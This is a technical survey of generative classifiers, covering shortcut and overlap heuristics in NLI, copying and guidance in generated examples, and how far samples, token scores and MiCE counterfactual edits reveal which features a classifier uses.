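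McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS to find out whether classifiers assume that word overlap means entailment. They generated its sentence pairs from templates, half of which follow this rule and half of which break it. For example, "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer", but "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". Four discriminative models trained on MultiNLI were nearly always right when the answer was entailment. When it wasn't, they mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would score 50%. BERT, one of the four, scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object.

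MultiNLI gave these models little evidence against the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A model could handle these 133 pairs by keeping the rule and adding one exception, that a dropped negation means contradiction. Both contradictions that Ding and colleagues print in their main text drop a "no" in this way. They come from models trained on SICK, but a model that had learned only the overlap rule and this exception would write the same kind of contradiction, so the two examples don't show whether the models understand negation.

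Ding and colleagues left tests on adversarial datasets to future work. Asael and colleagues tried a generative classifier on HANS, and it scored between 50.7% and 57.7% on the three parts. But they had designed this classifier to ignore overlap, by giving it the words that the two sentences share and having it predict the others. The two sentences in a training pair often had 20 or 30 tokens but only one or two in common, while those in HANS share almost all their words. They suspect that this mismatch caused the low scores, so we can't tell from this result whether a model like GenNLI learns the rule.

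### Resemblance without a copy mechanism

Resemblance also appeared in *Constructing a Natural Language Inference Dataset using Generative Neural Networks* (Starc and Mladenić, 2016), whose models had no copy mechanism. The goal was to replace SNLI's human-written hypotheses with generated ones. The best model used attention and learned a latent vector, a short list of numbers, for each training pair. The vector captures whatever the premise and label leave open about the hypothesis. To generate a new hypothesis, the program draws a random vector and takes the most probable word at every step, so all the variety comes from the vector.

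They measured resemblance with the Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − (distinct words in both sentences) / (distinct words in either sentence)

One premise was "A person throwing a yellow ball in the air." The generated entailment "A person is throwing a ball" shares four of the nine distinct words the two sentences have between them, so its distance from the premise is 0.56. The generated contradiction "A person is sleeping in a chair" shares three of eleven, for a distance of 0.73.

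This measure ignores word order, so the two sentences about the doctors and the lawyer have a distance of 0. It also depends on length. The two-word caption "A ball" would be copied entirely from the premise, yet its distance from the premise is 0.75, more than that of the sleeping sentence. The share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise handles this case better, at 100% for "A ball" and 57% for the sleeping sentence, but it also ignores word order.

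Starc and Mladenić varied the size of the latent vector from 2 numbers to 147. Larger vectors produced hypotheses that were more diverse and less close to their premises, but that contained more mistakes, such as "A person is reading a bank from london." Nothing else about the architecture changed, so the size of the latent vector can affect how closely hypotheses resemble their premises, even in a model without a gate.

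To estimate label compliance, the researchers ran a separate classifier, trained on the original SNLI data, on the generated pairs. Compliance was highest, at 64.2%, for the model with only two latent numbers, and it fell as the vector grew. Entailments accounted for most of the fall. They argue that extra variety harms entailments most because fewer sentences follow from a premise than contradict it or are merely compatible with it. In these experiments, the examples that stayed closest to the premise were also the most likely to fit their label.

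The 64.2% is an estimate, because the checking classifier was right on just 81.3% of SNLI's human-written test pairs. Some generated pairs were also ambiguous. In one premise a kid is hitting a baseball, and in the hypothesis the player is "trying to get the ball", which is an entailment or a contradiction depending on what "get" means. Even so, Starc and Mladenić read the output and found many hypotheses that would have been good examples of a different label.

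They then filtered the examples, keeping those for which the checking classifier gave the intended label a probability above a threshold, and trained new classifiers on what was left. Filtering improved accuracy up to a point, but when the threshold was too high, accuracy fell again because most of the remaining examples were trivial. The best generated dataset, filtered at 0.6, produced a classifier with 78.5% accuracy on SNLI's test set, compared with 81.2% for the original data. Combining the two datasets gave 82.0%.

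The 78.5% is due in large part to the filter. Without it, the same generator's examples gave 65.7%. Another of the paper's models had a label compliance of only 48.0%, but its filtered examples still gave 77.9%. Filtering also makes the examples less useful as evidence about the generator, because it keeps only those that a second classifier labels confidently.

### A contradiction that fits almost any premise

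A person could have written "A person is sleeping in a chair" without reading its premise, although the sentence looks more informative than a near-copy because it clearly fits its label and has little in common with the premise. Sleeping rules out almost any activity in a photo caption, and Gururangan and colleagues name "sleeping" as one of the words most closely associated with contradiction in SNLI. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024) examined part of SNLI, where 84% of the hypotheses containing the word were contradictions. If the rest were split evenly between the other two labels, "sleeping" alone would favour contradiction over either of them by about 10 to 1.

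Starc and Mladenić's appendix contains 21 more generated contradictions, for premises about a boy with a toy, a woman walking through a city and boys playing football. Six of the 21 mention sleep, television or a couch. The model seems to have learned a few all-purpose contradictions from the annotators. One could test this by having it generate a contradiction for a premise in which someone is already asleep. If it has learned only the all-purpose contradictions, it will probably write "sleeping" again.

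Large language models show the same pattern more strongly. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's annotators had received, and had each model write hypotheses for a third of the training premises. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's roughly 44,500 contradictions. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses identified the label 86% to 96% of the time, depending on which model wrote them, compared with 72% for the human-written ones. The models date from 2023, and the researchers sampled from them at a temperature of 0.75, which makes common phrases even more common.

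Some of the giveaway words came from the instructions. "Couch" marked Mistral's contradictions and "catch" marked Llama's neutral hypotheses, and both words occur in the two-dog example that SNLI's annotators saw.

Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 of GPT-4's pairs by hand and still agreed with 94.3% of the labels, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI. High label compliance therefore doesn't guarantee that a hypothesis depends on its premise in any interesting way.

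### Copying the source and copying the training data

GPT-4's swimmers are repetitive, but they don't come from the premise. A model can also copy from its training data. A phrase copied from the premise should change when the premise changes. A phrase memorised in training is more likely to stay, and a search of the training set can find it.

Starc and Mladenić report that only 0.06% of their generated examples were identical to examples in the original dataset. This rules out wholesale repetition of training pairs, but it doesn't rule out the model taking a hypothesis from one training premise and attaching it to another, as one might suspect of the sleeping sentence. Proebsting and Poliak's check has a similar gap, because they compared each generated hypothesis with the human-written one for the same premise and label. They found an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.2.

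Comparing each generated hypothesis with every training hypothesis would show which ones repeat the training data. It could also confirm whether GenNLI took "in a busy area" from that data.

### Remedies and what they cost

Sampling is the mildest remedy. At temperature 1 it draws from the same distribution that the classifier uses, so any copying that remains comes from the model itself. Its disadvantage is lower-quality output. Ott and colleagues found that translation models spread too much probability over poor outputs, which made samples worse than beam search results.

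Minimum Bayes risk decoding is a compromise that draws many samples and keeps the one most similar to the others. In the experiment where 10% of the training data were copies, it reduced copies in the output from around 50% to below 10%. But the selected texts are more typical than ordinary samples, so counting features in them will overestimate how often the common ones occur.

Limiting the copy gate is more drastic. Retraining with a restricted gate, as Choi and colleagues did, produces a different classifier. Lowering the gate only during generation keeps the classifier, but the examples then come from a distribution that it doesn't use to classify. Limiting the gate may also make the content less accurate. In Choi and colleagues' human evaluation, readers rated most pairs of summaries as ties. When they had a preference, they more often found the restricted model's summaries more original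 and the standard model's more faithful to the article.

A third option is to decode on the contrast between labels. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, use a small generative classifier to steer a larger language model. At each step, they reweight every candidate for the next word:

new probability ∝ P(word | earlier words) × P(label | earlier words and this word)^ω

The first factor comes from the large model, and the second comes from the small one by Bayes' rule. The strength of the steering is set by ω, a number above 1. Whatever the two labels have in common cancels out of the second factor. Krause and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on film reviews, which favours words like "cinematic" under both "positive" and "negative". The contrast removes that preference, and it would also remove a preference for copied words that both labels share.

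We can apply this to the earlier table by using GenNLI's own probabilities under "contradiction" in place of the large model's, with ω = 2 and equal evidence for both labels so far. The probability of "contradiction" given "not" is 0.40/0.45 = 0.89, and given "playing" it is 0.55/1.45 = 0.38. After reweighting, "not" has a probability of 78% and "playing" 19%. Greedy decoding now writes "not", which makes the effect of the label visible. But a sampler would write "not" 78% of the time, although the classifier's own probability for it is 40%.

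Classifier-free guidance does something similar for diffusion models. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) describes it as replacing p(x|y) with a reweighted distribution proportional to

p(x|y) × (p(x|y) / p(x))^(γ − 1)

where γ = 1 leaves the model unchanged and larger values strengthen the label, usually at the expense of diversity. He, Rojas and Tao (2025), in *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, worked out the consequences for models that generate text by filling in blanks. When the output is a single word, guidance samples exactly from the reweighted distribution, and at γ = 3 the calculation is the same as the one that gave 78% for "not". Outputs that only one label can produce gain probability, and outputs that several labels share lose it. As guidance grows without limit, the shared outputs disappear. In a model like GenNLI, those would include much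 of the copied text, so a reader of strongly guided examples might never learn how much the model copies.

He and colleagues show that with two words, guidance generally doesn't sample from the reweighted distribution either. *What does guidance do?* (2024) describes a similar proof for continuous data in a simple case where all the distributions are bell curves.

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, derive an exact formula that shows how far guidance can move the samples. In one of their examples, the distribution for a label has two peaks, at −3 and 3, and the distribution without a label has one peak at 0. At a guidance scale of 3, the formula puts the peaks near −8 and 8, where the distribution for the label has almost no probability. Guidance exaggerates the label's features and reduces the samples'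 diversity by pulling them towards a single point. They found both effects in large image models.

Contrastive decoding is therefore best for finding candidate words. Once it finds one, such as "not", the unmodified model gives that word's probability under each label. Printing the ratio of these probabilities beside every word of a generated text takes only one extra pass through the network per additional label.

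## Whether a generated feature is one the classifier uses

A feature can be prominent in examples generated from a generative classifier without affecting how it classifies inputs. Careful sampling can make the examples faithful to the classifier's distribution for each label, p(x|y), but the classifier chooses a label by comparing p(x|y) across labels. In the simplest sense, a classifier uses a feature if changing it, with the rest of the input fixed, changes the log-likelihood ratio between labels.

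In an appendix to their 2025 paper on shortcuts, Li and colleagues call generated samples a built-in method of interpretation. They say that generating a feature is "sufficient but not necessary" to show that the classifier uses it. They argue briefly that it isn't necessary, but their claim that it is sufficient doesn't hold in general.

### A classifier whose samples are almost all unrelated

The argument starts with any generative classifier and any other distribution, p_other(x), that doesn't depend on the label. Mixing the two gives a new classifier:

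p̃(x|y) = λ p(x|y) + (1 − λ) p_other(x)

With λ = 0.01, only one sample in a hundred comes from the original model, whatever the label. If the original model generates film reviews and p_other generates recipes, there is an 82% chance that 20 samples generated for the positive label will all be recipes.

Yet the new classifier makes the same decisions. For any two labels y and y′,

p̃(x|y) − p̃(x|y′) = λ [p(x|y) − p(x|y′)]

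The p_other term cancels and λ is positive, so the label with the higher probability under the original model also has the higher probability under the mixture.

This proof needs equal label priors. Otherwise, the difference that decides the label is

λ [p(x|y) p(y) − p(x|y′) p(y′)] + (1 − λ) p_other(x) [p(y) − p(y′)]

and the extra term favours whichever label is more common. Take the toy model of two-word reviews from the start, and mix 1% of it with 99% of a distribution that gives each of the four possible reviews a probability of 0.25:

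| | Original model | Mixture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of "slow slow" if positive | 0.04 | 0.2479 |
| Probability of "slow slow" if negative | 0.49 | 0.2524 |
| Decision with equal priors | negative (92% confident) | negative (50.4% confident) |
| Decision if 75% of reviews are positive | negative | positive |

Even with equal priors, the mixture preserves the decision but not the confidence. The recipes are a more extreme case. If p_other never produces a film review, every review becomes exactly 100 times less probable under both labels. The ratio between labels stays the same, so the confidence and the decision do too, even with unequal priors.

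Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020) take nearly the opposite view in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*. Their image classifier generated only textures for the label "frog", and they conclude that it recognises frogs by texture alone. They reason that a feature the model doesn't generate doesn't contribute positively to the likelihood, so the classifier will ignore it. But a feature that is rare under one label counts against that label when it appears. A model that never generates blue frogs may well treat blue as strong evidence against "frog". Classifying frog pictures with the texture intact and the shape scrambled would be a better test of their conclusion.

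### Visible differences that carry no weight

Generating a feature isn't sufficient to show that the classifier uses it. A feature that is always equally probable under every label adds nothing to the log-likelihood ratio. Li and colleagues, who claim that generation is sufficient, probably had in mind features that change with the label. But when features are correlated, even a clear difference between labels isn't enough.

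Linear discriminant analysis, or LDA, is a simple generative classifier that shows why. It models the inputs for each label as a bell-curve distribution, with a separate mean for each label and one covariance matrix Σ for both. The log-likelihood ratio is then a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, with weights

w = Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the two means. Suppose there are two features, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If the means differ by d₁ in one feature and d₂ in the other, the weights are

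w₁ = (d₁ − 0.8 d₂) / 0.36 and w₂ = (d₂ − 0.8 d₁) / 0.36

| Difference between the means | Weights | What samples show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0.8) | (1, 0) | Both features differ between labels |
| (1, 0) | (2.78, −2.22) | Only one feature differs between labels |

For the top row, suppose a nurse measures blood pressure with an accurate cuff and a cheap one, and the cheap cuff's reading is 0.8 times the accurate reading plus random error. Ill patients have higher readings on both. With the same test requirements as before, about 25 samples per label are enough to detect this difference in the cheap cuff's readings. But the classifier gives those readings no weight, because they add no information to the accurate cuff's.

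*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that fits the bottom row. A disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while blood pressure normally rises with age. The classifier needs age to determine whether a reading is high for that patient, but samples of ill and healthy patients have the same age distribution, so a reader would conclude that age is irrelevant. With both features measured in standard deviations from the healthy average, a blood pressure of 1 at average age gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the disease. The same blood pressure at one standard deviation above average age gives odds of 2.3 to 1 against it.

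Statisticians call a feature like age a suppressor variable. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derive the suppressor's weight for any correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. It is −c s₁/s₂ times the weight of the informative feature, so a suppressor that varies little (small s₂) can have a much larger weight. Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting and weather may act as suppressors in photographs.

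A visible difference between labels is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the classifier to use a feature. The weight w₂ depends on the difference that remains between labels when the other feature has the same value, which is the numerator of its formula, d₂ − 0.8 d₁. A reader could find this difference by comparing only ill and healthy patients with equal blood pressure. Doing the same with generated texts would require finding samples that match in everything except one feature, which is rarely possible.

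Haufe and colleagues go further and argue that suppressors make the phrase "using a feature" questionable. In one of their examples, the first input is the target minus a nuisance quantity, and the second is the nuisance itself. The best model adds the two inputs with equal weight, but its output is statistically independent of the nuisance because the second input only cancels the nuisance in the first. If the nuisance were a protected attribute such as gender, a large weight on it wouldn't show that the model favours one gender.

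They would call a feature important only if it has a statistical association with the target. Samples are well suited to finding such associations. In LDA, multiplying the weights by Σ gives back the difference between the means, which is visible in the samples. Wilming and colleagues analyse an explanation method that uses the same multiplication and correctly gives the suppressor zero importance. Samples can therefore show which features the model associates with a label, but the weights show which features would change its decision.

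### Why training on the ratio lets samples drift

The mixture with recipes is artificial, but ordinary training can also separate good decisions from good samples. The log-probability of an input together with its label has two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x)

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* that these parts are very unequal. With ten labels, knowing the label saves at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. A 32 × 32 colour image contains 3,072 numbers, which take about 10,750 bits to describe at 3.5 bits each. Generative training therefore barely penalises a model for ignoring the label. After this kind of training, their model classified only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Adding a loss for the label raised accuracy to 83.2% but made the fit to the images slightly worse.

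A loss that scores only the label, such as GenNLI's infinilog loss, depends only on the ratios between the probabilities of x under different labels. Suppose there are two labels, and a human-written hypothesis has a log-probability of −20 under the correct one and −22 under the other. If training changes these to −50 and −60, the log odds for the correct label rise from 2 to 10 and the loss improves. But the hypothesis is now about ten trillion times less probable under the correct label. Since probabilities must add up to one, the lost probability has moved to other texts, which the model will generate instead, and the loss puts almost no constraint on what those texts look like.

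Ardizzone and colleagues measured this drift on CIFAR-10, and Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, measured it on ImageNet. Both groups used normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that can compute an image's probability exactly and generate images when run backwards. They varied how much the training depended on the label term:

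| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Bits per number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary generative training | 38.3% | 4.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | Image and label terms balanced | 89.7% | 5.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label term only | 91.3% | 17.27 |
| ImageNet | Label term with weight 1 | 67.3% | 4.34 |
| ImageNet | Label term with weight 32 | 76.2% | 22.68 |
| ImageNet | Label term only | 76.3% | 47.01 |

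More bits mean the model assigns real images a lower probability. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 brightness levels would need 8 bits per number. The label-only models need more, so they fit photographs worse than a model of pure static would. In the last step on ImageNet, the bits per number double while accuracy rises by only 0.1 points. One would expect this if nothing in the training keeps p(x) near the data.

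GenNLI's sentences deteriorated in a similar way. Ding and colleagues print three hypotheses from before and after fine-tuning. One went from "A group of children in uniforms is standing at a gate" to "A group in uniforms at uniforms is gate and one is kissing mother." The water-gun contradiction became "There is child child holding a water gun with water." Both new sentences are ungrammatical, but the second still omits the premise's "no", which is the evidence for its label. Three examples can't show that fine-tuning generally preserves such evidence, but they are consistent with it preserving little else.

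Classifying accurately and generating good images still conflict somewhat when a network is trained to do both. *JEM++* (2021) improves the training of energy-based classifiers, which are networks of this kind. Accuracy and image quality rose together for about 100 passes through the data, but further gains in accuracy then made the images worse.

Better images don't guarantee a better classifier either. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model Is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, built classifiers from visual autoregressive (VAR) models, which generate an image as a series of token grids, from coarse to fine. The largest model generated better images than the smallest, with an FID of 5.3 compared with 12.0 (lower is better), but its accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes was 65.0%, compared with 83.3% for the smallest. Chen and colleagues explain that a large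 model can predict the fine details from the coarse ones even when it has the wrong label, so the label contributes less. They also fine-tuned the models to raise an image's probability under its correct label and lower it under a wrong one, relative to the original model. This improved both accuracy and FID at every size, so the two goals don't always conflict.

### Blond men in CelebA

Li and colleagues used samples to check a classifier for a known shortcut. The classifier's task was to tell blond people from everyone else in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Very few of the blond people are men, so a classifier can rely on gender instead of hair color. At several points during training, they generated a "blond" image from the same starting noise with a deterministic sampler, so any change in the image came from training.

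The earliest image had obvious flaws, although the classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two labels, was already 90%. The classifier can label a photograph correctly even if the photograph is very improbable under the correct label, as long as it is even less probable under the other. Li and colleagues concluded from the later images that blond men had become more probable and that the model was linking hair colour to gender less strongly.

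One starting noise can't show how common blond men are in the model's distribution, and even an exact count wouldn't show how much the classifier uses gender. Suppose men make up 5% of the blond people in the training data and 50% of the others. A model that fits the data perfectly will reproduce those shares, so its samples will clearly show the shortcut. On its own, a face being male then favours "not blond" by 10 to 1, or 2.3 units of log-likelihood. But if a blond man's hair pixels contribute 20 units in favour of "blond", the classifier still labels him correctly.

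Worst-group accuracy is a more direct test. The researchers divide the test data by label and shortcut, for example into blond men, blond women, other men and other women, and report the lowest group accuracy. On CelebA, the generative classifier scored 69.4% on its worst group and 91.2% overall, compared with 50.5% and 92.4% for an ordinary discriminative classifier.

### Do generative classifiers rely less on shortcuts?

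Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of classifier on five datasets. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the shortcut is the background. CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic, and mentions of groups such as Muslims or gay people can act as a shortcut. Camelyon and FMoW, which contain tissue slides and satellite images, also test how well a classifier copes with data from a new hospital or a later period. All accuracies are percentages:

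| Dataset | Discriminative: ordinary test | Discriminative: hard test | Generative: ordinary test | Generative: hard test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 50.5 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon | 95.2 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 27.5 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 53.3 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The hard test is the worst group, data from a new setting, or both. The generative classifier did better on it than the discriminative one every time. Some of the gaps shrink when the comparison includes discriminative methods designed to resist shortcuts. The best of these scored 68.9% on the worst group in CelebA and 58.1% on the worst group in CivilComments. Part of the large gain on Waterbirds may come from the generative classifier's pre-trained image encoder. With a simple encoder fitted only to the training images, the classifier's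 worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still almost twice the discriminative score. On Camelyon, the simple encoder did better than the pre-trained one.

Their explanation is that a discriminative classifier can fit most training examples with the shortcut alone. Its loss on those examples then approaches zero, so they provide little signal for learning anything else. A generative classifier always has more of the input to predict. On CivilComments, the training signal from typical examples quickly vanished in the discriminative model but not in the generative one, which supports this explanation.

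But a classifier can model a feature without using it, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They use artificial data to study how an LDA classifier weighs its features. In this data, a core feature has mean +1 or −1 depending on the label, a shortcut feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, and many other features are noise. When the core feature's standard deviation was 0.15, LDA needed as few as 16 training examples to give the shortcut almost no weight, while logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart, needed thousands. When the standard deviation was 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and hard test data.

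The weight formula explains much of this change. With unlimited training data, the shortcut contributes 4.4 units to the log-likelihood ratio in both cases. A typical value of the core feature contributes 89 units when its standard deviation is 0.15, but only 5.6 when it is 0.6. When the two features point to different labels, the classifier is almost always right in the first case and right 63% of the time in the second. The shortcut looks the same in samples from both models, so counting how often it appears would not reveal that one of them depends on it.

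Kasa and colleagues, in their 2026 study of shortcuts, argue that comparing LDA with logistic regression is unfair because LDA has an exact solution that suits bell-curve data, while logistic regression finds its solution step by step. They therefore compared two neural networks of nearly equal size, a discriminative one with 17,410 parameters and a generative one with 18,440, using similar artificial data and the same optimiser. The discriminative network did better overall and on the worst group, whatever the amount of data. The generative network fell to nearly random performance as they added noise features. A model that had learned only the shortcut would still be about 90% accurate on data like its training data, so a collapse on such data would suggest a poorly fitted distribution more than reliance on the shortcut.

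Kasa and colleagues then created a shortcut in SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative, by having a language model rewrite the sentences in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English. In the most extreme version, 90% of the positive training sentences were in slang and 90% of the negative ones in Shakespearean English, while the test sentences got their style at random. Accuracy on the worst of the four groups, one for each combination of label and style, dropped to nearly zero for a generative classifier based on GPT-2, compared with about 27% for BERT, a discriminative model. The gap grew steadily as the shortcut got stronger. The paper also reports an overall accuracy of about 90% for both models. That figure can't come from a test set with equal numbers in all four groups, because failing one group entirely would limit overall accuracy to 75%.

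Both research teams tested CivilComments, and their results conflict. The table gives overall accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, with the medium-sized models from the 2026 study:

| Classifier | Li and colleagues | Kasa and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discriminative encoder | 90.6%, 53.3% | 91.7%, 43.3% |
| Generative, label before the text | 79.8%, 61.4% | 89.7%, 27.1% |
| Label after the text | 91.7%, 35.4% | 91.6%, 52.9% |

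One possible explanation is how readily each generative classifier calls a comment toxic. The smallest generative model in the 2026 study had 88.6% accuracy overall and 0% on its worst group, which Kasa and colleagues call a complete failure on the hardest subgroup. But a classifier that called every comment non-toxic would get the same accuracy and the same weighted F1 score, 0.833, if 88.6% of the comments were non-toxic. Such a classifier would score zero on toxic comments about any group, even without using the demographic shortcut.

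Li and colleagues' generative classifier seems to err in the other direction. Its overall accuracy of 79.8% is lower than it would be if it always answered "non-toxic", so it probably calls many harmless comments toxic. That tendency would raise its accuracy on toxic comments, and with it the worst-group score if the worst group is a toxic one. The two teams also used different metrics to choose their models. Li and colleagues used an average that counts both labels equally, while Kasa and colleagues used weighted F1, which gives more weight to the common label. Someone could test this explanation by adjusting the threshold for "toxic" in every model until their overall accuracies match, and then comparing the worst groups.

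The threshold doesn't explain the last row, where the overall accuracies are almost identical but the worst-group scores differ by more than 17 points. Differences in architecture and training could explain this gap. Chance could too, since Kasa and colleagues trained their language models with a single random seed. One closely matched comparison does support Li and colleagues. Their label-first and label-last models had the same architecture and number of parameters as a third model trained only to predict the label, which scored 35.7% on the worst group.

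The two studies' artificial data may also represent different conditions. Li and colleagues found that discriminative classifiers do better than generative ones when there is little noise to overfit or when the core feature is unreliable. Their main example had 1,024 noise features, while the main configuration in the 2026 study had two. This difference could explain the discriminative network's advantage in the 2026 study, but not why the generative network got worse as the noise increased.

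Chen and colleagues found that their VAR classifier had no general advantage on unusual images. On sketches, it scored 34.0%, compared with 45.5% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 53.7% for a diffusion classifier. They suggest that diffusion classifiers are robust because they learn to remove noise, not because they are generative. If so, knowing only that a classifier is generative does little to help predict which features it will use.

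### Scoring the parts of a real input

Instead of generating new examples, a reader can take a real input and calculate how much each part of it contributes to the decision. Chen and colleagues do this with their VAR classifier, which represents an image as 680 tokens across several scales. They give each token a score:

score = log p(token | coarser scales, y) − log p(token | coarser scales)

A positive score means that the label y makes this token more probable than it would be without a label. Computing all the scores takes only two passes through the network. Subtracting one label's scores from another's cancels the term without a label and leaves each token's share of the log-likelihood ratio between the two labels. This is the same calculation as the word-by-word split for GenNLI.

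In a photograph of a little blue heron, the scores picked out the regions that favoured "little blue heron" over "goose". In another, the evidence for "green mamba" came from the snake's head and not from the green leaf behind it. The scores can also help explain mistakes. One photograph's correct label was "modem", but it also showed a laptop, and the classifier labelled it "laptop".

This method avoids the problem with the recipe mixture. The mixture's samples are nearly all recipes, but a real film review still gets exactly the same total evidence as before. The method also works for classifiers whose samples have drifted from the data, since it doesn't generate anything.

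Chen and colleagues tested the scores by adding tokens in order of importance and, separately, removing them in the same order. If the ranking is good, the probability of the correct label should rise early in the first test and fall early in the second. Their comparison methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate each token's importance from 5,000 altered versions of the input. For the fine-tuned classifier, the token scores did slightly better than LIME on both tests and clearly better than SHAP. Without fine-tuning, LIME was clearly the best. However, removing a token here means leaving its term out of the sum. The image stays the same, and the model still uses the removed token to predict finer ones. The tests therefore measure how well a ranking accounts for the sum and can't show how the classifier would respond to a changed image.

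The scores also depend on the order in which the model reads the input. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 1.5 on the accurate cuff and 1.4 on the cheap one, and the total evidence for the disease is 1.0. If the model reads the accurate cuff first, that reading gets 1.0 and the cheap one gets zero. If it reads the cheap cuff first, the cheap reading gets 0.8 and the accurate one only 0.2, although the classifier and its decision are the same. A patient's age would score zero if the model read it before blood pressure, even though age changes what the blood pressure means. VAR models read coarse scales first, so a low score for a fine detail may only mean that the coarse layout had already provided the same evidence.

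## Small edits that change the label

Token scores divide up the evidence for a decision the classifier has already made. To learn how it would label a different input, someone has to change the input and run the classifier again. A counterfactual edit is a version of an input that has been changed to get a different label.

### The nearest input with another label

Ideally, the edit is the input closest to x that the classifier f assigns to a chosen label y′:

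x* = argmin over x′ of d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′

The distance d could be the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced. An edit is valid if the classifier gives the edited input the label y′, and minimal if no input closer to the original gets that label.

In the toy model of two-word reviews, with equal priors, the classifier labels only "good good" positive, so both words of "slow slow" must change to make it positive. If three quarters of all reviews are positive, the classifier also labels "good slow" positive, and changing one word is enough. The samples for each label stay the same because they are generated without using the prior, but the counterfactual edit changes because it depends on the classifier's decision.

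A freely sampled positive review would differ from a long negative review in almost every word, so a reader couldn't tell which differences changed the label. A near-copy can also be uninformative. For example, "good slow" is close to "slow slow" but, with equal priors, has the same label, so it reveals little about where the label changes. A near-copy is informative only if the label actually changes and no smaller edit would have changed it. The unintended copying in GenNLI's hypotheses meets neither condition.

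Running the classifier once shows whether an edit is valid, but checking that it is minimal is easy only for the smallest edits. If adding "not" to "A man is playing a flute" changes the label from entailment to contradiction, the edit must be minimal, because no edit is smaller than one word. Other one-word edits, such as replacing "flute" with "drum", may also work, and each shows only one way across the boundary between the labels. The number of alternatives grows quickly for larger edits. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a 20-word sentence has about 200,000 versions with one word replaced and about 19 billion with two.

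The nearest valid edit can also be useless. For images, it may be speckle too faint to see. For text, one adversarial method turned "I am very disappointed with the service" into "I am very witty with the service". Most editing methods therefore also require the result to read like natural text. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) argues that, for classifiers in general, an edit has to reach a region that real data supports, and that crossing the boundary doesn't guarantee this.

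### How MiCE finds an edit

In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) use two networks to search for small edits that change the label. One is the classifier under study, which stays fixed. The other is an editor based on T5, a pre-trained language model that fills in blanks.

The editor first learns which words go with which label. For each training text, a program computes the gradient of the label's logit with respect to every word's embedding. A large gradient means a small change to that embedding would strongly affect the logit. The program blanks out the 20% to 55% of words with the largest gradients and puts the label in front of the text. The editor learns to restore the missing words.

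To edit a new text, MiCE works as follows:

1. Take the classifier's second most probable label as the target, and put it in front of the text.
2. Blank out a share of the words, again those with the largest gradients.
3. Have the editor fill in the blanks 15 times, sampling a different version each time.
4. Run the classifier on every version. If one of them gets the target label, try a smaller share of blanks, and otherwise try a larger one. This binary search has four levels and covers shares from 0% to 55%.
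5. If no version has reached the target label, keep the three that came closest and edit them again, for up to three rounds.

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on classifiers for three tasks. They measured edit size as the number of inserted, deleted or replaced words, divided by the length of the original:

| Task | Edits that reached the target label | Average edit size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDb) | 100% | 17.3% |
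| Newsgroup posts, six topics | 99.2% | 26.1% |
| Reading comprehension, multiple choice (RACE) | 91.5% | 33.1% |

The flip rate, the share of edits that change the label, is a poor measure of edit quality. When the researchers blanked out random words in the film reviews instead of the influential ones, the flip rate was still 100%, but the average edit grew to 25.7% of the text. When they never gave the editor any labels, it still reached the target label 99.4% of the time, but the average edit was 36.9% of the text. A search that keeps trying until the classifier changes its answer will usually succeed, so edit size is a better way to compare methods.

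Even the smallest of these edit sizes is an upper limit on how much of the text had to change to flip the label. In a 230-word review, 17.3% is about 40 words, and MiCE doesn't check whether changing 39 would have been enough.

### Which parts come from the editor

In MiCE, the classifier determines which words to blank out and which versions to accept. The editor supplies the replacement words, and it has learned what texts with the target label usually contain. The editor can add typical details that the classifier doesn't use, so, as with images from a trained generator, a detail in an edit may not reflect what the classifier has learned.

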